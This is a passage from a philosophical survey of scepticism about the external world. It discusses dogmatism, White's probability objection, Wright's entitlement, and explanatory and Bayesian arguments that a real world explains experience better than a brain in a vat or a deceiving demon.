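Vogel replies that Ruth might still be unable to distinguish a state that includes the cup from one that does not, and that she then could not tell whether she was being massively deceived. Disjunctivists can answer that even if a deceived person cannot tell that something is wrong, it does not follow that Ruth cannot tell when nothing is wrong, as with the stroke patients who do not notice their blindness. Williamson also argues that nobody can always tell what their own experience is like. A man who feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon may warm up so slowly that at some moment he still feels cold but is not in a position to know it. If so, it is too strict to require that Ruth's evidence consist only of things she can always recognise, since even how things seem to her would not qualify.

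But Vogel's example of the identical twins is a problem for disjunctivists that does not depend on any claim about evidence. On their account, if you see Homer, you are in a state that includes Homer and not his twin Rex, yet you still cannot know by sight that it is Homer. Seeing a thing is evidently not enough for knowing which thing it is, so Ruth needs some further reason to think that seeing a cup is enough for knowing that it is a cup and not a computer's signal. Silins objects that such views give too little justification to people who are deceived and too much to people who are not. If scientists put Ruth's brain in a vat last night and she now seems to see her kitchen, it would be odd to call her belief in the cup less reasonable than it was yesterday.

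### White's probability objection

Suppose Ruth wakes in hospital after an accident, with her arms under the blanket, and does not know whether the surgeons saved her hands. Let V be the hypothesis that she is a handless brain in a vat and that the computer is about to give her the experience of seeing her hands. She gives V a probability of 0.01, which is generous. If V is true, she is certain to have the experience, E. If V is false, the chance is 0.5. The total probability of E is then

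P(E) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

She now lifts her arms and seems to see two hands. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of V:

P(V | E) = P(V) × P(E | V) / P(E) = 0.01 / 0.505 ≈ 0.02

The probability that Ruth is in a vat has nearly doubled. Whenever a hypothesis guarantees an experience, having the experience makes the hypothesis more probable, unless the hypothesis was already impossible or the experience already certain. So the experience can't justify her in rejecting V.

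*Problems for Dogmatism* (White 2006) uses reasoning of this kind against Pryor. If Ruth has hands, V is false, so she can't be more confident that she has hands than that V is false. The experience lowers her confidence that V is false from 0.99 to about 0.98. Her confidence that she has hands therefore can't now exceed her earlier confidence that she was not in a vat. White concludes that the experience can justify her belief that she has hands only if she already has independent justification for rejecting V, a requirement dogmatists deny.

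Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* retells an example from White that doesn't involve brains in vats. While you are asleep, someone draws one of three cards from a hat and follows the instruction on it. The three instructions are to replace your hands with perfect fakes, to leave them alone, and to cut them off and leave the stumps. Before you look, your confidence that you don't have fake hands should be two thirds. Then you seem to see a hand, which rules out the stumps, so your confidence that you don't have fakes should fall to one half.

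The calculation applies only to hypotheses that predict the experience. As Silins notes, the hypothesis that there are no concrete things at all does not predict that Ruth will seem to see hands, because it implies that there is no Ruth. The argument in that form therefore does not apply to Moore's conclusion that there is an external world. But a sceptic can supply a hypothesis that does predict the experience, such as Descartes' suggestion that an unknown faculty in him produces all his sensations.

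Silins accepts the calculation and keeps part of dogmatism. He argues that Ruth does have independent justification for rejecting V, but that her experience gives her justification for believing in her hands that does not rest on it. Similarly, nobody can have reason to believe "this is a hand" without the concept of a hand, and anyone with the concept also has reason to believe that a hand is a hand. Yet Ruth's belief that this is a hand does not rest on the belief that a hand is a hand. Moretti finds the comparison unconvincing because the calculation shows more than that the two justifications go together. It also shows that Ruth's justification for believing in her hands cannot exceed her justification for rejecting V, and the most natural explanation is that the first rests on the second.

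Other defenders of dogmatism have changed the rules of probability. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, explore what happens if we are uncertain which logic is correct and so do not take the classical rules for granted. Silins regards revising probability theory as a last resort unless dogmatists can show that we need the revision elsewhere.

Moretti's own reply resembles the one Miller gives in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, and does not change the rules. White calculates what Ruth should think when she learns "I seem to see hands". But according to the dogmatist, her experience also gives her a reason to believe "I have hands", and Miller argues that she should revise her other beliefs in light of that too. He uses Richard Jeffrey's rule, which applies when an experience makes a claim more probable without making it certain. Suppose the experience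 raises Ruth's confidence that she has hands from 0.5 to 0.95. V could be true only if she had no hands, and she gave it a probability of 0.01, which is one fiftieth of the 0.5 she gave to having none. If V keeps the same share of the remaining 0.05, the experience lowers its probability from 0.01 to 0.001.

This shows that a dogmatist can reason consistently with probabilities, but not that the dogmatist is right, since the figure of 0.95 comes from dogmatism and not from the rules. Moretti concedes to White that once a person forms the belief that she is having an experience of hands, her justification for rejecting the fakes goes down. Ruth usually meets the sceptic while she is thinking about how things seem to her, so she would lose the benefit just when she wanted it. Moretti also says that if we may use considerations such as simplicity to decide how probable a hypothesis is beforehand,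 dogmatism probably adds nothing to the case against the sceptic.

Disjunctivists and followers of Williamson have a shorter reply to White's objection. If Ruth's evidence is that she sees her hands, or that she has them, its probability given V is zero, so her evidence refutes V. But this reply assumes that Ruth has the kind of evidence the sceptic says she lacks.

### The burglar alarm

Most dogmatists accept the closure principle, so they think Ruth can infer "I am not a handless brain in a vat" from "I have hands". Many people feel that this makes knowledge too easy. Stewart Cohen imagined a father buying a red table for his son. The boy worries that it may be a white table under red lights. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. The son would be right to be dissatisfied, although the dogmatist seems to allow each step.

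Vogel uses a burglar alarm to explain what is wrong with relying on a signal to rule out a fault in its source. An intruder would set off the alarm, but so would a short circuit inside it. Suppose that when it rings you know that someone has broken in. It follows that the alarm did not ring because of a short circuit with no break-in, and you might try to learn this by deduction. But the alarm can't detect its own short circuits, and you have added only a step of logic. Vogel then imagines that the alarm sends a message to your phone saying that an intruder has set it off, and that an engineer has programmed the phone to deduce the consequence and display "Alarm not activated by a short circuit rather than a break in!" Adding a sensor for electrical faults would have improved the system, but reprogramming the phone does not, and it can hardly make a difference if you do the same deduction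 in your head.

Moore's defenders can answer that deduction sometimes takes us beyond what we perceive. You can see that there is a zebra in the pen, and although you cannot see the conjunction of that fact and a theorem of logic, you can know it by deduction. Vogel agrees, but says that in this case you already had everything you needed and only had to put it together in thought. If Ruth cannot see that she is not in a vat, thinking about what she does see will not supply what is missing.

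They could also require a detector to respond differently when a claim is false, but not require this of a deduction from its readings. If an alarm would also ring in a short circuit, you cannot learn from the alarm alone that there was no short circuit, but you could learn it by deduction. Vogel objects that this splits knowledge into two very different things, and defenders of this view would have to explain what makes both of them knowledge.

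In practice you would probably be right to dismiss the short circuit when the alarm rang, because you already knew that alarms of this make rarely develop faults. The deduction adds nothing to that knowledge. The example suggests, as Vogel believes, that if Ruth is right to dismiss the vat, she too has some reason that does not come from looking at her hands.

Some dogmatists see a milder fault in Moore's proof: it cannot help anyone who already doubts the conclusion. Silins replies that Moore need not have been addressing a doubter, and that the proof would look no better if he weren't. Silins accepts that the proof gives Moore no new justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis, but holds that Moore's experience still justifies his belief that he has hands. The burglar alarm example therefore counts much more against the inferences dogmatists draw from Ruth's belief in the cup than against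 their account of how she comes to have that belief.

### Trust without evidence

Crispin Wright gives a conservative explanation of why Moore's proof fails. In one of his examples, you see Jones put a cross on a piece of paper, conclude that he has voted, and infer that an election is taking place. But the cross is evidence of voting only if you already have reason to think that there is an election and not, say, a rehearsal for a play, so seeing it can't be what first gives you that reason. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) argues that dogmatism is too problematic to help with scepticism. On Wright's own account, perception works in the same way as the voting example. Ruth's experience supports her belief in the cup only if she is already entitled to assume that there is a material world which experience broadly reflects.

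In his half of Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*, Wright discusses several kinds of knowledge in which evidence for a particular belief depends on a more general claim. Daniel's behaviour supports the belief that he is in pain only if Ruth may assume that there are other minds, and memories support beliefs about yesterday only if the world did not begin today. Ruth seems to be caught in a circle, because she needs the general claim before she can have evidence about any particular cup or pain, but only particular cups and pains could give her evidence for the general claim.

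Wright accepts that Ruth cannot get evidence in this way for the general claim that there is a material world. But a sceptic needs to show that she has no warrant for the claim, meaning no rational right to accept it, and her lack of evidence shows this only if all warrant consists in evidence. Wright proposes another kind of warrant, which he calls entitlement, a right to accept something even though nobody has evidence for it. If Ruth were entitled to accept that there is a material world, this would break the circle, because her experience could then support her belief in the cup.

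Part of the case for justification without inference comes from how enquiry works. To check the weather by looking out of the window, Ruth has to assume that her eyes are working. She could have them tested, but then she would have to rely on the optician and the instruments. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), Wright holds that Ruth is entitled to trust these assumptions, and he does not treat this trust as ordinary belief. As Pedersen summarises the idea in *Entitlements, good and bad*, she may trust them provided that she has no sufficient reason to think them false.

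Wright grants the dogmatists that a small child can know by looking that there is a bird on the feeder, without any view about whether her own eyes work. But he thinks the situation is different when someone claims to know. If you announce that a blue jay has landed and a friend asks whether you take your eyes to be working, you can't sensibly reply that you have no opinion and don't need one. You have to say, "Of course." Ruth is in this position when she answers a sceptic, and Wright thinks she needs the entitlement to back up her "of course". Graham and Pedersen's *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* identifies Tyler Burge as the other main source of the idea, but Burge uses the word "entitlement" differently. His entitlement belongs to perceptual beliefs themselves, so it is closer to Pryor's immediate justification.

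If Ruth merely trusts that there is an external world, it is hard to see how she can be sure that there is a cup in it. Her lack of evidence for the world seems to spread to every belief that depends on it, which philosophers call the leaching problem. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* (2016) argues that the most stable version of Wright's view cannot answer the strongest form of this problem. The opposite difficulty is that Ruth seems able to turn mere trust into justification. She trusts that she is not a handless brain in a vat, and so her experience justifies her in believing that she has hands. She then deduces that she is not a handless brain in a vat, and now seems to have justification for believing what she could only trust before. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright has underestimated this problem. If he denies that the deduction gives her justification, he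 has to explain why justification does not carry over to a consequence that Ruth can plainly see.

Many critics also think that an entitlement of this kind is too easy to get. Pedersen calls one such objection the generality problem. A woman might believe that a guardian spirit advises her through unbidden thoughts, but only on matters that nobody can check. She can't consult the spirit without trusting that it exists and that the thoughts come from it. She has no particular evidence against this, and any attempt to confirm it would involve listening for more thoughts. Her trust seems to meet the same conditions as Ruth's trust in a material world.

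Wright requires that any attempt to justify the assumption rest on others that are no more secure. That stops Ruth from trusting a thermometer without testing it when she could, but it does not rule out the woman's trust in the spirit. Wright could add that the woman can easily give up consulting spirits, whereas Ruth would have almost nothing left to enquire into if she gave up her senses. He takes a related idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defended generalising from experience on the ground that if any method of prediction works, this one will, so we lose nothing by using it. Ruth does have more to lose than the woman. That gives her a reason to go on trusting her senses, but it does not make a world of cups any more likely to exist than the spirit.

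## The external world as the best explanation of experience

A right to trust her senses would let Ruth carry on as before, but it would give her no reason to think that cups are likelier to exist than guardian spirits. Philosophers who want to give her such a reason usually look for it in the character of her experience as a whole. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. Ruth's sensory experience comes to her whether she wants it or not, it follows regular patterns, and what she sees fits with what she hears and touches.
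2. A world of lasting objects that affect her senses explains this better than any rival hypothesis does.
3. It is reasonable to believe a hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do.
4. So it is reasonable for Ruth to believe in a world of lasting objects.

If this is right, the sceptic's underdetermination argument fails, because Ruth has more reason to believe in the cup than in the vat. This reply is aimed at a sceptic who accepts this kind of reasoning about the neighbours' recycling bin and denies only that Ruth can use it to draw conclusions about anything beyond her own experience. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan 2018) follows Vogel in calling this opponent the "domestic" sceptic.

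### Locke's signs and Russell's cat

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke listed signs that our sensations come from things outside us. If he turned his eyes to the sun at noon, he could not help seeing light, though he could recall or dismiss a memory of the sun at will. Heat that hurt him did not hurt when he remembered it. The senses also confirm each other, since anyone who sees a fire and suspects it is imaginary can put a hand in it. When Locke wrote, he knew in advance what marks would appear on the paper, but once they were there he could not choose to see different ones. He also noted that people who lack a sense organ never have the sensations it produces.

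Some of these signs are much better evidence than others. Locke's remark about sense organs assumes that there are organs and other people who lack them. Descartes had already noticed that dreams are involuntary too. Locke thought that real pains differ in important ways from dreamed ones, as Beebe mentions, but a demon who can produce the look of a fire can presumably also produce the pain of a burn. The agreement between the senses and the success of our predictions are better evidence. A demon could arrange these as well, but they call for an explanation, and the hypothesis that there is a fire explains them.

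Russell presented the argument as a comparison of hypotheses. He granted that life might be one long dream, but thought this a less simple explanation of the facts than supposing that there are objects independent of us. He imagined a cat that appears first in one part of a room and then in another. We naturally suppose that it walked across. But if the cat consists only of someone's visual experiences, it was nowhere while that person looked away, and then it suddenly began to exist in a new place. It also gets hungry between meals, and it would be odd for its appetite to grow while it did not exist. Russell wrote that moving patches of colour are "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football".

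His last remark assumes that the cat feels hungry, which a sceptic about minds would question, but the argument doesn't need that assumption. When the cat eats a full bowl after a day out of sight, this can be explained by its body using up food all day, whether or not it feels anything. Similarly, Ruth's tea is cold when she comes back to the kitchen because it kept cooling while she was away.

The cat is a good objection to the hypothesis that only Ruth's experience exists, but a much weaker one to the hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat. A computer could keep a record of the cat and update its position and hunger while Ruth was looking elsewhere. Carter explains in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism* that Vogel concedes a sceptical hypothesis of this kind can match common sense in the features that Russell relied on.

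### Vogel's dilemma

Vogel's *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990) argues that a sceptic who says only that a demon causes Ruth's experience explains very little, a point Reynolds also makes. This claim does not explain why she seems to see a white cup rather than a blue jug.

The sceptic can add detail until every item in the ordinary explanation has a counterpart in the sceptical hypothesis, which makes the two isomorphic. In one of Vogel's examples, wind comes through a window, so you feel a draught, and it moves a sheet of paper, so you see the paper move. In the computer version, a wind file causes the feeling of a draught and activates a paper-motion file, which makes you seem to see the paper move. The causes and effects are arranged in the same way, so it is hard to see how one explanation could be better than the other.

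Vogel replies that the computer hypothesis needs a law that the physical-world hypothesis does not. Ruth has never found her cup and her teapot in exactly the same place. If they are physical objects, he argues, this needs no special explanation, because it is a necessary truth that two physical objects cannot be in one place at one time. In the computer, the cup and the teapot are files, and each file contains three coordinates, perhaps (2, 1, 0) for the cup and (3, 1, 0) for the teapot. Vogel calls the physical feature of the machine that records a file's coordinates a "pseudo location". The coordinates are not real locations, and nothing about files stops two of them from containing the same numbers. To explain why Ruth never finds two things in one place, the sceptic therefore has to add a rule that no two files may share coordinates, which makes the hypothesis more complicated.

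Carter denies that it is a necessary truth that two things cannot be in the same place. He argues that we learn from physics which things can share a place. Electrons obey an exclusion principle that physicists discovered in the 1920s, but particles called bosons do not. Some philosophers also think that a statue and the clay it consists of are two objects in one place. Hasan adds that if cups are made of tiny particles, forces between the particles may be what keeps one cup out of another. The real-world hypothesis would then also need a law to keep objects apart, and it would lose the advantage Vogel claims for it.

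Vogel has a better example in the geometry of triangles, where no side can be longer than the other two put together. If the cup is one metre from the teapot and the teapot is two metres from the door, the cup cannot be five metres from the door. But a machine could store the numbers 1, 2 and 5 as easily as any others. Its numbers must obey the rule to give Ruth the experiences she actually has. Vogel argues that this requirement doesn't explain why the numbers do obey the rule, so the sceptic needs another law to explain it.

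This works against a computer whose files merely stand in for places, but Hasan finds it less effective against a demon. Suppose the demon deceives Ruth by imagining a space with a cup, a teapot and a door in it. If no triangle can have one side longer than the other two together, the demon cannot imagine one that does, so the necessity holds in his thoughts as it does in real space. The American philosopher Kevin McCain considered a similar objection in 2014 and replied that the demon need not have chosen a plan involving a space, or stuck to it, so the sceptic still has to assume some regularity that the real-world hypothesis does without. Hasan answers that the real world did not have to contain this arrangement of objects either, or to remain so stable. If he is right, this argument does not favour the real-world hypothesis over the demon hypothesis, and any advantage must have another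 source.

### How things look from different places

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour asks us to imagine turning over a matchbox at close range. We experience a series of flat shapes that change gradually and join up in a regular way, as if they were distorted views of the sides of a single box. The obvious explanation is that they are. Hasan agrees but thinks BonJour has not explained what makes the shapes views of the same thing, and he uses the geometry of perspective to explain this.

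In 1436 Leon Battista Alberti described a method of drawing that amounts to tracing a scene on a window. If Ruth closes one eye and traces a cup on a sheet of glass, she draws a projection of it. Given the shape of an object and the position of the eye, geometry determines the projection. Working backwards is harder, because many different objects could produce the same tracing. Three lines that meet in a Y could come from the corner of a box, or from three separate sticks at different distances that happen to line up.

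Ruth can tell a corner from sticks by moving her head. The lines of a corner will change length and angle but stay joined, while the sticks will appear to separate. A round plate projects a circle or a straight line from only a few positions and an ellipse from nearly everywhere else, so she should expect a plate to produce a long run of changing ellipses with an occasional circle. From the window of a moving train, she sees the bushes beside the track rush past while a barn near the horizon hardly moves. A single supposition, that she is travelling sideways past things at different distances, explains all their speeds.

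Hasan argues that the real-world hypothesis is better because a good explanation accounts for a lot with a little, and this one explains every view of every object by one kind of process, projection. Suppose instead that a computer has one file for a plate and another for each of its appearances. Something has to link the plate file, at each position setting, with the right appearance, and the sceptic has so far supplied only a long list of separate links. An isomorphic hypothesis has a counterpart for each item in the ordinary explanation, but its links need not all be of one kind.

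But a sensible programmer wouldn't write a separate link for each view. Computer games store a three-dimensional model of a scene and use a single method to calculate what to show from any position. BonJour uses "digital" for hypotheses like this, in which something contains a representation of an ordinary world and produces the experiences that such a world would cause. He contrasts them with "analog" explanations, which appeal directly to the features of objects. A digital explanation works only if the represented world would have caused the experiences and the mechanism copies its effects successfully. The ordinary explanation needs only the first condition, so BonJour tentatively suggests that it could fail in fewer ways. He is tentative because an all-powerful being could not fail to copy the effects, which would remove the extra risk.

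Hasan replies that, to match the ordinary explanation, the demon needs an idea for every object and moving part, and must also intend to deceive. This also answers people who think a demon is simpler than a universe because it is only one thing. If the sceptic drops the intention and says that the demon's ideas cause Ruth's experiences directly, Hasan asks why she experiences only the middle-sized things around her, when the demon must also have ideas of atoms and distant galaxies. On the ordinary view, she experiences only what affects her sense organs.

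The sceptic can add that if the demon imagines a whole world, he imagines Ruth's eyes and brain too. On the ordinary view, the states of her brain cause her experiences, so the sceptic can suppose that the demon's ideas of those states do the same. Then the limits on what she experiences have the same explanation in both cases, and the demon doesn't have to intend them. The ordinary view keeps only the small advantage of doing without the demon, whose only role is to have the ideas. And on Chalmers' view, if a hypothesis that copies the world this closely is true, Ruth's cup exists after all, so the change that improves the sceptic's hypothesis also makes it less of a threat.

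### Whether a demon does just as well

A rival explanation of Ruth's experience is that a demon, a powerful person, wants her to believe, falsely, that things are much as they seem. Lycan denies that this explains her experience as well as a real world does, and Bergmann has answered him point by point.

Lycan claims that the real-world hypothesis is far more conservative, meaning that it fits better with what we already believe. Bergmann objects that most of what we already believe comes from perception, which is what is in dispute. Bergmann is surely right that Ruth can't count her belief in cups as a reason to think cups exist here.

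Lycan also thinks that the real-world hypothesis is neater, because it leaves fewer questions unanswered. If there is a demon, we still have all our old questions about the universe, and we also have to ask who he is, what he wants and how he deceives us. Bergmann replies that we would not have all the old questions. Someone who believes in the demon need only explain why there seem to be stars, not how they formed, and the explanation for every such appearance is that the demon wants Ruth to believe in it.

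That answer is unsatisfactory because it would work equally well whatever Ruth saw. If her cup had been blue, the demon would have wanted her to believe in a blue cup. To explain why it is white and has a chip in the rim, the sceptic has to say what is in the demon's plan, and the same questions then arise about the plan. In the real world, the rim is chipped because Daniel dropped the cup, whereas in the plan it is chipped either because the demon included Daniel's dropping it or for no reason. Lycan therefore has the stronger argument, though if the plan is detailed enough to answer the original questions, the only new ones are about the demon himself.

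Lycan and Bergmann agree that the common-sense and demon hypotheses predict the same experiences. Lycan adds that the demon might show himself now and then. Bergmann replies that this would be evidence for a vainer or less competent demon, and against the one they were discussing. Lycan's last objection is that the demon hypothesis is parasitic, since all its predictions come from common sense. Bergmann answers that scientists often keep most of an existing theory and change one part, and nobody thinks the new theory is worse for that.

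Susanna Rinard has proposed a rival explanation without a demon. According to Cabrera's *Kevin McCain and Ted Poston's Best Explanations*, she suggests that the simplest view may be that only experiences exist and that they follow their own laws. This view does away with physical objects, the laws that govern them, and any laws that connect them to experience. Cabrera notes that the gain in simplicity is smaller if, as David Lewis thought, we should count only the kinds of thing a theory includes and not the number of things.

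But we don't know that the laws of experience are simple unless someone can state them without mentioning physical conditions. The phenomenalists could not say what Ruth would experience in the kitchen without mentioning such conditions. Russell's cat raises the same difficulty, because a law about Ruth's experiences would have to connect the cat's full bowl in the morning to its empty bowl at night, although she experienced nothing of the cat in between.

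Even an explanation that is clearly better than its rivals might be a poor one. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objects that the best of the hypotheses we have thought of may be the best of a bad lot, and Vogel's real-world hypothesis is better than its closest rival by only one law. Carter does not think this objection is serious. It applies to every inference to the best explanation, including those scientists make, and a hypothesis that differs from a good explanation by a single law is not a bad one. Hasan argues only that the real-world hypothesis is much better than the traditional sceptical ones. He grants that we are justified in believing it only if it is more probable than all its rivals combined.

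### What there is to explain

So far Ruth has described her experience as orderly without challenge, but Ernest Sosa doubts that she can collect enough facts about it to support a theory as rich as common sense. If she says, "The cup looks the same whenever I come back to the kitchen," she has assumed that there is a kitchen and that she came back to it. If she relies only on how things seem to her now and how she remembers them seeming before, Sosa thinks she will not find the correlations she needs to infer an external world.

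Carter considers this the main difficulty for Vogel's argument, and thinks it applies to Ruth's concepts as well as her facts. Ruth needs the idea of objects that take up space even to notice that things never appear to overlap, and Carter doubts that she could get this idea from patterns of colour without already being acquainted with objects.

Hasan's examples partly answer Sosa's doubt. Ruth can report that an elliptical shape grew rounder while the shapes around it also changed, without mentioning a plate or the position of her head. She only has to describe patterns in experiences she has actually had, which is much easier than translating every statement about tables into statements about possible experiences. But if Schwitzgebel is right that we describe our own visual experience badly, such reports are less reliable than they seem.

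Carter's worry about concepts seems weaker. If Carruthers is right about vision, Ruth never had to build the idea of an object out of colours. It is also unclear why the origin of an idea should matter. Nobody could have got the idea of an electron just by looking at laboratory instruments, yet physicists can ask whether electrons explain the readings.

Littlejohn (2014), in *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism*, raises a problem about time for the explanatory argument. He says its defenders mostly want to explain why experiences of one sense are coherent and regular, why the different senses agree, and why objects usually appear where and as we expect. No single experience has these features, so we have to remember our earlier experiences to know about them. But scientists could have made a brain in a vat a moment ago and given it false memories of years of orderly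 experience.

Littlejohn thinks this leaves the argument's defenders with a dilemma. They say that one look at her hand can't justify Ruth in believing she has a hand, because she might be a deceived brain. By the same reasoning, one apparent memory can't justify her in believing she had a certain experience yesterday, and she then has no data to explain. If they allow that an apparent memory can justify a belief despite the possibility of deception, they have no principled reason to deny that a look at her hand can too. In that case the dogmatists are right and the explanatory argument is unnecessary.

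Ruth's past experiences are not part of the external world as the sceptic has defined it, so a sceptic who doubts only the external world does not dispute her memories of them. In Littlejohn's scenario, however, those memories are in doubt too. Rinard considers a reply that uses only Ruth's present experience. Her visual field is orderly, and she seems to remember a great many experiences that fit together. Perhaps the best explanation is that she had those experiences in a world of lasting objects. The sceptic will answer that a scientist who implanted memories would make them fit together. Ruth must then compare the world and the demon's plan as explanations again, with her memories now among the things to explain. She also loses some of her best evidence, because the bushes and the barn do not move at different speeds in a single moment.

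### Whether anyone reasons like this

Hardly anyone has inferred that a cup exists from the changing ellipses of its rim. Sosa asks whether the argument is supposed to describe how we actually know about cups or only how we could. If we could construct the argument but haven't, he says, our ordinary beliefs are like a theorem that someone has "accepted through a guess or a blunder". That person doesn't know the theorem is true, even though a proof exists.

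McCain has built the explanatory idea into a general theory of justification, which he calls Phenomenal Explanationism. An early version of its central claim, described in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book *Evidentialism and Epistemic Justification*, is that a belief fits someone's evidence if it is part of the best explanation available to that person of why they have the evidence, or follows logically from that explanation. Ruth's belief that there is a cup could meet the first condition, and her belief that she is not in a vat could meet the second. *Explanatory Solutions to Skeptical Problems* (McCain 2025) combines this claim with the view that a person's evidence consists of how things appear to them.

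On McCain's theory, an appearance gives some justification because its being true would best explain it, whereas on Huemer's principle it does so just by being an appearance. McCain's theory may therefore give a better verdict on Jill, whose unfounded belief that Jack is angry makes his face look angry to her, at least if she can see that her suspicion better explains how he looks.

McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, raises Sosa's question against the theory. If McCain is right that our appearances are best explained by their truth, Ruth has good reason to believe that the cup is there, but her belief is justified only if she holds it for that reason. McAllister argues that most people are not disposed to recognise such considerations, let alone to rely on them when they form beliefs without reflecting. If so, hardly anybody bases their beliefs on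 the justification McCain identifies, even though nearly everybody has it.

Hasan (2026), in *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism*, agrees that the theory over-intellectualises ordinary perception. He also finds a gap in McCain's case against scepticism about memory, and he questions whether sceptical hypotheses involve the additional commitments that McCain attributes to them. The last objection is surprising, because Hasan argued in 2018 that a deceiver needs an additional intention. McCain replied to both critics in the same year, in *Defending Explanatory Solutions*. According to its abstract on the website PhilPeople, he holds that none of the criticisms undermines his theory.

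One response is to use the explanatory argument to show how we improve perceptual knowledge rather than how we first acquire it. Carter, following Sosa, distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Ruth has animal knowledge of the cup if her belief is correct because of a reliable ability to recognise cups, even if she has never thought about that ability. Later she may notice how well the things she knows fit together, and conclude that her senses are reliable because that best explains why they fit. She then has reflective knowledge as well. This account is plausible, and it does not require small children to reason about rival hypotheses. But it assumes that Ruth already has perceptual knowledge, which the sceptic denies.

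The modest reading that Sosa found inadequate may be enough to answer a sceptic. The sceptic claims that suspending judgment is the only reasonable attitude, and Ruth refutes this if she can produce a good reason to believe in the cup, even one that first occurred to her during the argument. But the modest reading can't support the ordinary conviction that she knew about the cup all along.

### Why a good explanation should be true

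Every version of the argument relies on the claim that better explanations are more reasonable to believe. Van Fraassen suspects that we value simplicity and explanatory power because of human interests and pleasures, which have no bearing on what is true. Lycan answers that being a good explanation is the most basic thing that can make a hypothesis worth believing, so demanding further support begs the question. Bergmann finds this hard to accept, because someone who became convinced that good explanations were no more likely to be true than bad ones would surely stop treating a good explanation as a reason for belief.

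Ruth can't defend this kind of reasoning to the sceptic by pointing to its past successes, because she knows about them only through her senses and other people's reports. In *The Abductivist Reply to Skepticism* (2009), Beebe argues that most versions of the explanatory argument are open to fatal objections, and that only those that justify this reasoning a priori, without relying on experience, can escape them. He thinks these versions also face serious challenges but aren't hopeless.

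Richard Fumerton's *Reasoning to the Best Explanation* (2017) is more pessimistic. It concludes that explanation does not seem to be a fundamental source of reasonable belief. Fumerton has long argued that inference to the best explanation is really generalisation from past cases. For example, you infer from the neighbours' bottles that they had a party, because you know from experience that parties produce bottles. If all such inferences work this way, the explanatory argument fails, because Ruth cannot generalise from cup-experiences to cups.

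Ruth Weintraub, whose essay Cabrera also reviews, replies that generalisation can't be our only form of inference, since it never leads from things we have observed to a new kind of thing that nobody can observe. Anyone who thinks that physicists have good reason to believe in electrons therefore seems to need another form of inference. That shows how much we rely on it, but not that we are right to. We can't justify it by arguing that it has succeeded because it is a good method, and that this is the best explanation of its success, because other methods can also be used to support themselves. Weintraub's example is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has happened before. The rule has usually failed, so applying it to its own record predicts that it will work next time.

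A defender who follows Beebe's advice must explain how anyone could know, without relying on experience, that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. Hasan's *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference* (2017) addresses the objection that no account of probability allows such knowledge. It favours an approach that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. If such relations exist, Ruth could in principle recognise by reflection that her experience makes a world of objects more probable than a demon, much as she recognises that one statement follows from another. Many philosophers doubt that we can recognise such relations.

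Beebe replies separately to those who reject the method altogether. On his account, a hypothesis is sceptical only if it would explain our evidence. He argues that if explanatory merit had nothing to do with what we should believe, a demon should worry us no more than the suggestion that Dretske's zebras are lions, which would explain nothing we see. The sceptic can reply that she adopts Ruth's standards only to argue against her, but while she does so, Ruth is entitled to use them too.

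## How probable the external world is, given experience

Whether better explanations are more likely to be true is a question about probability, and Bayes' rule shows how to compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. Let R be the real-world hypothesis, that a world roughly as it appears to be causes Ruth's experience. Let B be the hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat, and let E be her experience. In its odds form, the rule is

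P(R | E) / P(B | E) = P(R) / P(B) × P(E | R) / P(E | B)

The left-hand side is how many times more probable R is than B, given Ruth's experience. On the right, P(R) / P(B) is the ratio of the priors, which are the probabilities of the hypotheses before she takes the experience into account. P(E | R) / P(E | B) is the ratio of the likelihoods, which are how probable the experience would be if each hypothesis were true. If the priors are equal and the experience is 20 times as likely in a real world as in a vat, the real world is 20 times as probable as the vat. Anyone who thinks the real world is more probable therefore has to find an advantage for it in the priors or the likelihoods.

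### What a vat would lead Ruth to expect

Sceptics point out that no experience could refute the vat hypothesis, since the computer could produce any experience. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that this is the hypothesis's flaw. If Ruth knows only that scientists are stimulating a brain, she has almost no idea what the brain will experience.

To show how few possible experiences make sense, Huemer programmed a computer to colour each point in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid at random. He made 200 of these images, and they all looked like television static. He has no doubt that you could watch such images for the rest of your life without seeing one that looked like a picture of something. If every possible course of experience were equally likely in a vat, Ruth would almost certainly experience noise.

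A sceptic will object that scientists would not choose a brain's experiences at random. Huemer agrees that we should instead consider what the scientists might want and be able to do. They might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, improve its character or show it a possible future. He thinks many of these aims make more sense than perfectly imitating a bland life in the early twenty-first century. Ruth has also never noticed a hardware failure, a computer delay or an error in a program that might run to billions of lines. Only a small share of possible scientists would have both the aim and the skill to give her the life she has.

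Huemer gives no figure for that share, but invented numbers show how the argument works. Let C be the fact that Ruth's experience is coherent, meaning it seems to show lasting objects and no faults in any machinery. Suppose C has probability 0.8 if R is true and 0.001 if B is true. If R and B have equal priors, then R is 800 times as probable as B given C.

The figure of 0.001 is open to dispute because it depends on guesses about hypothetical scientists. If they want to simulate their own past, as in Bostrom's simulation argument, they may produce ordinary lives. If one vat in ten were used this way, the odds would be only 8 to 1. If the computer can overwrite Ruth's memories, she might also have noticed faults and forgotten them.

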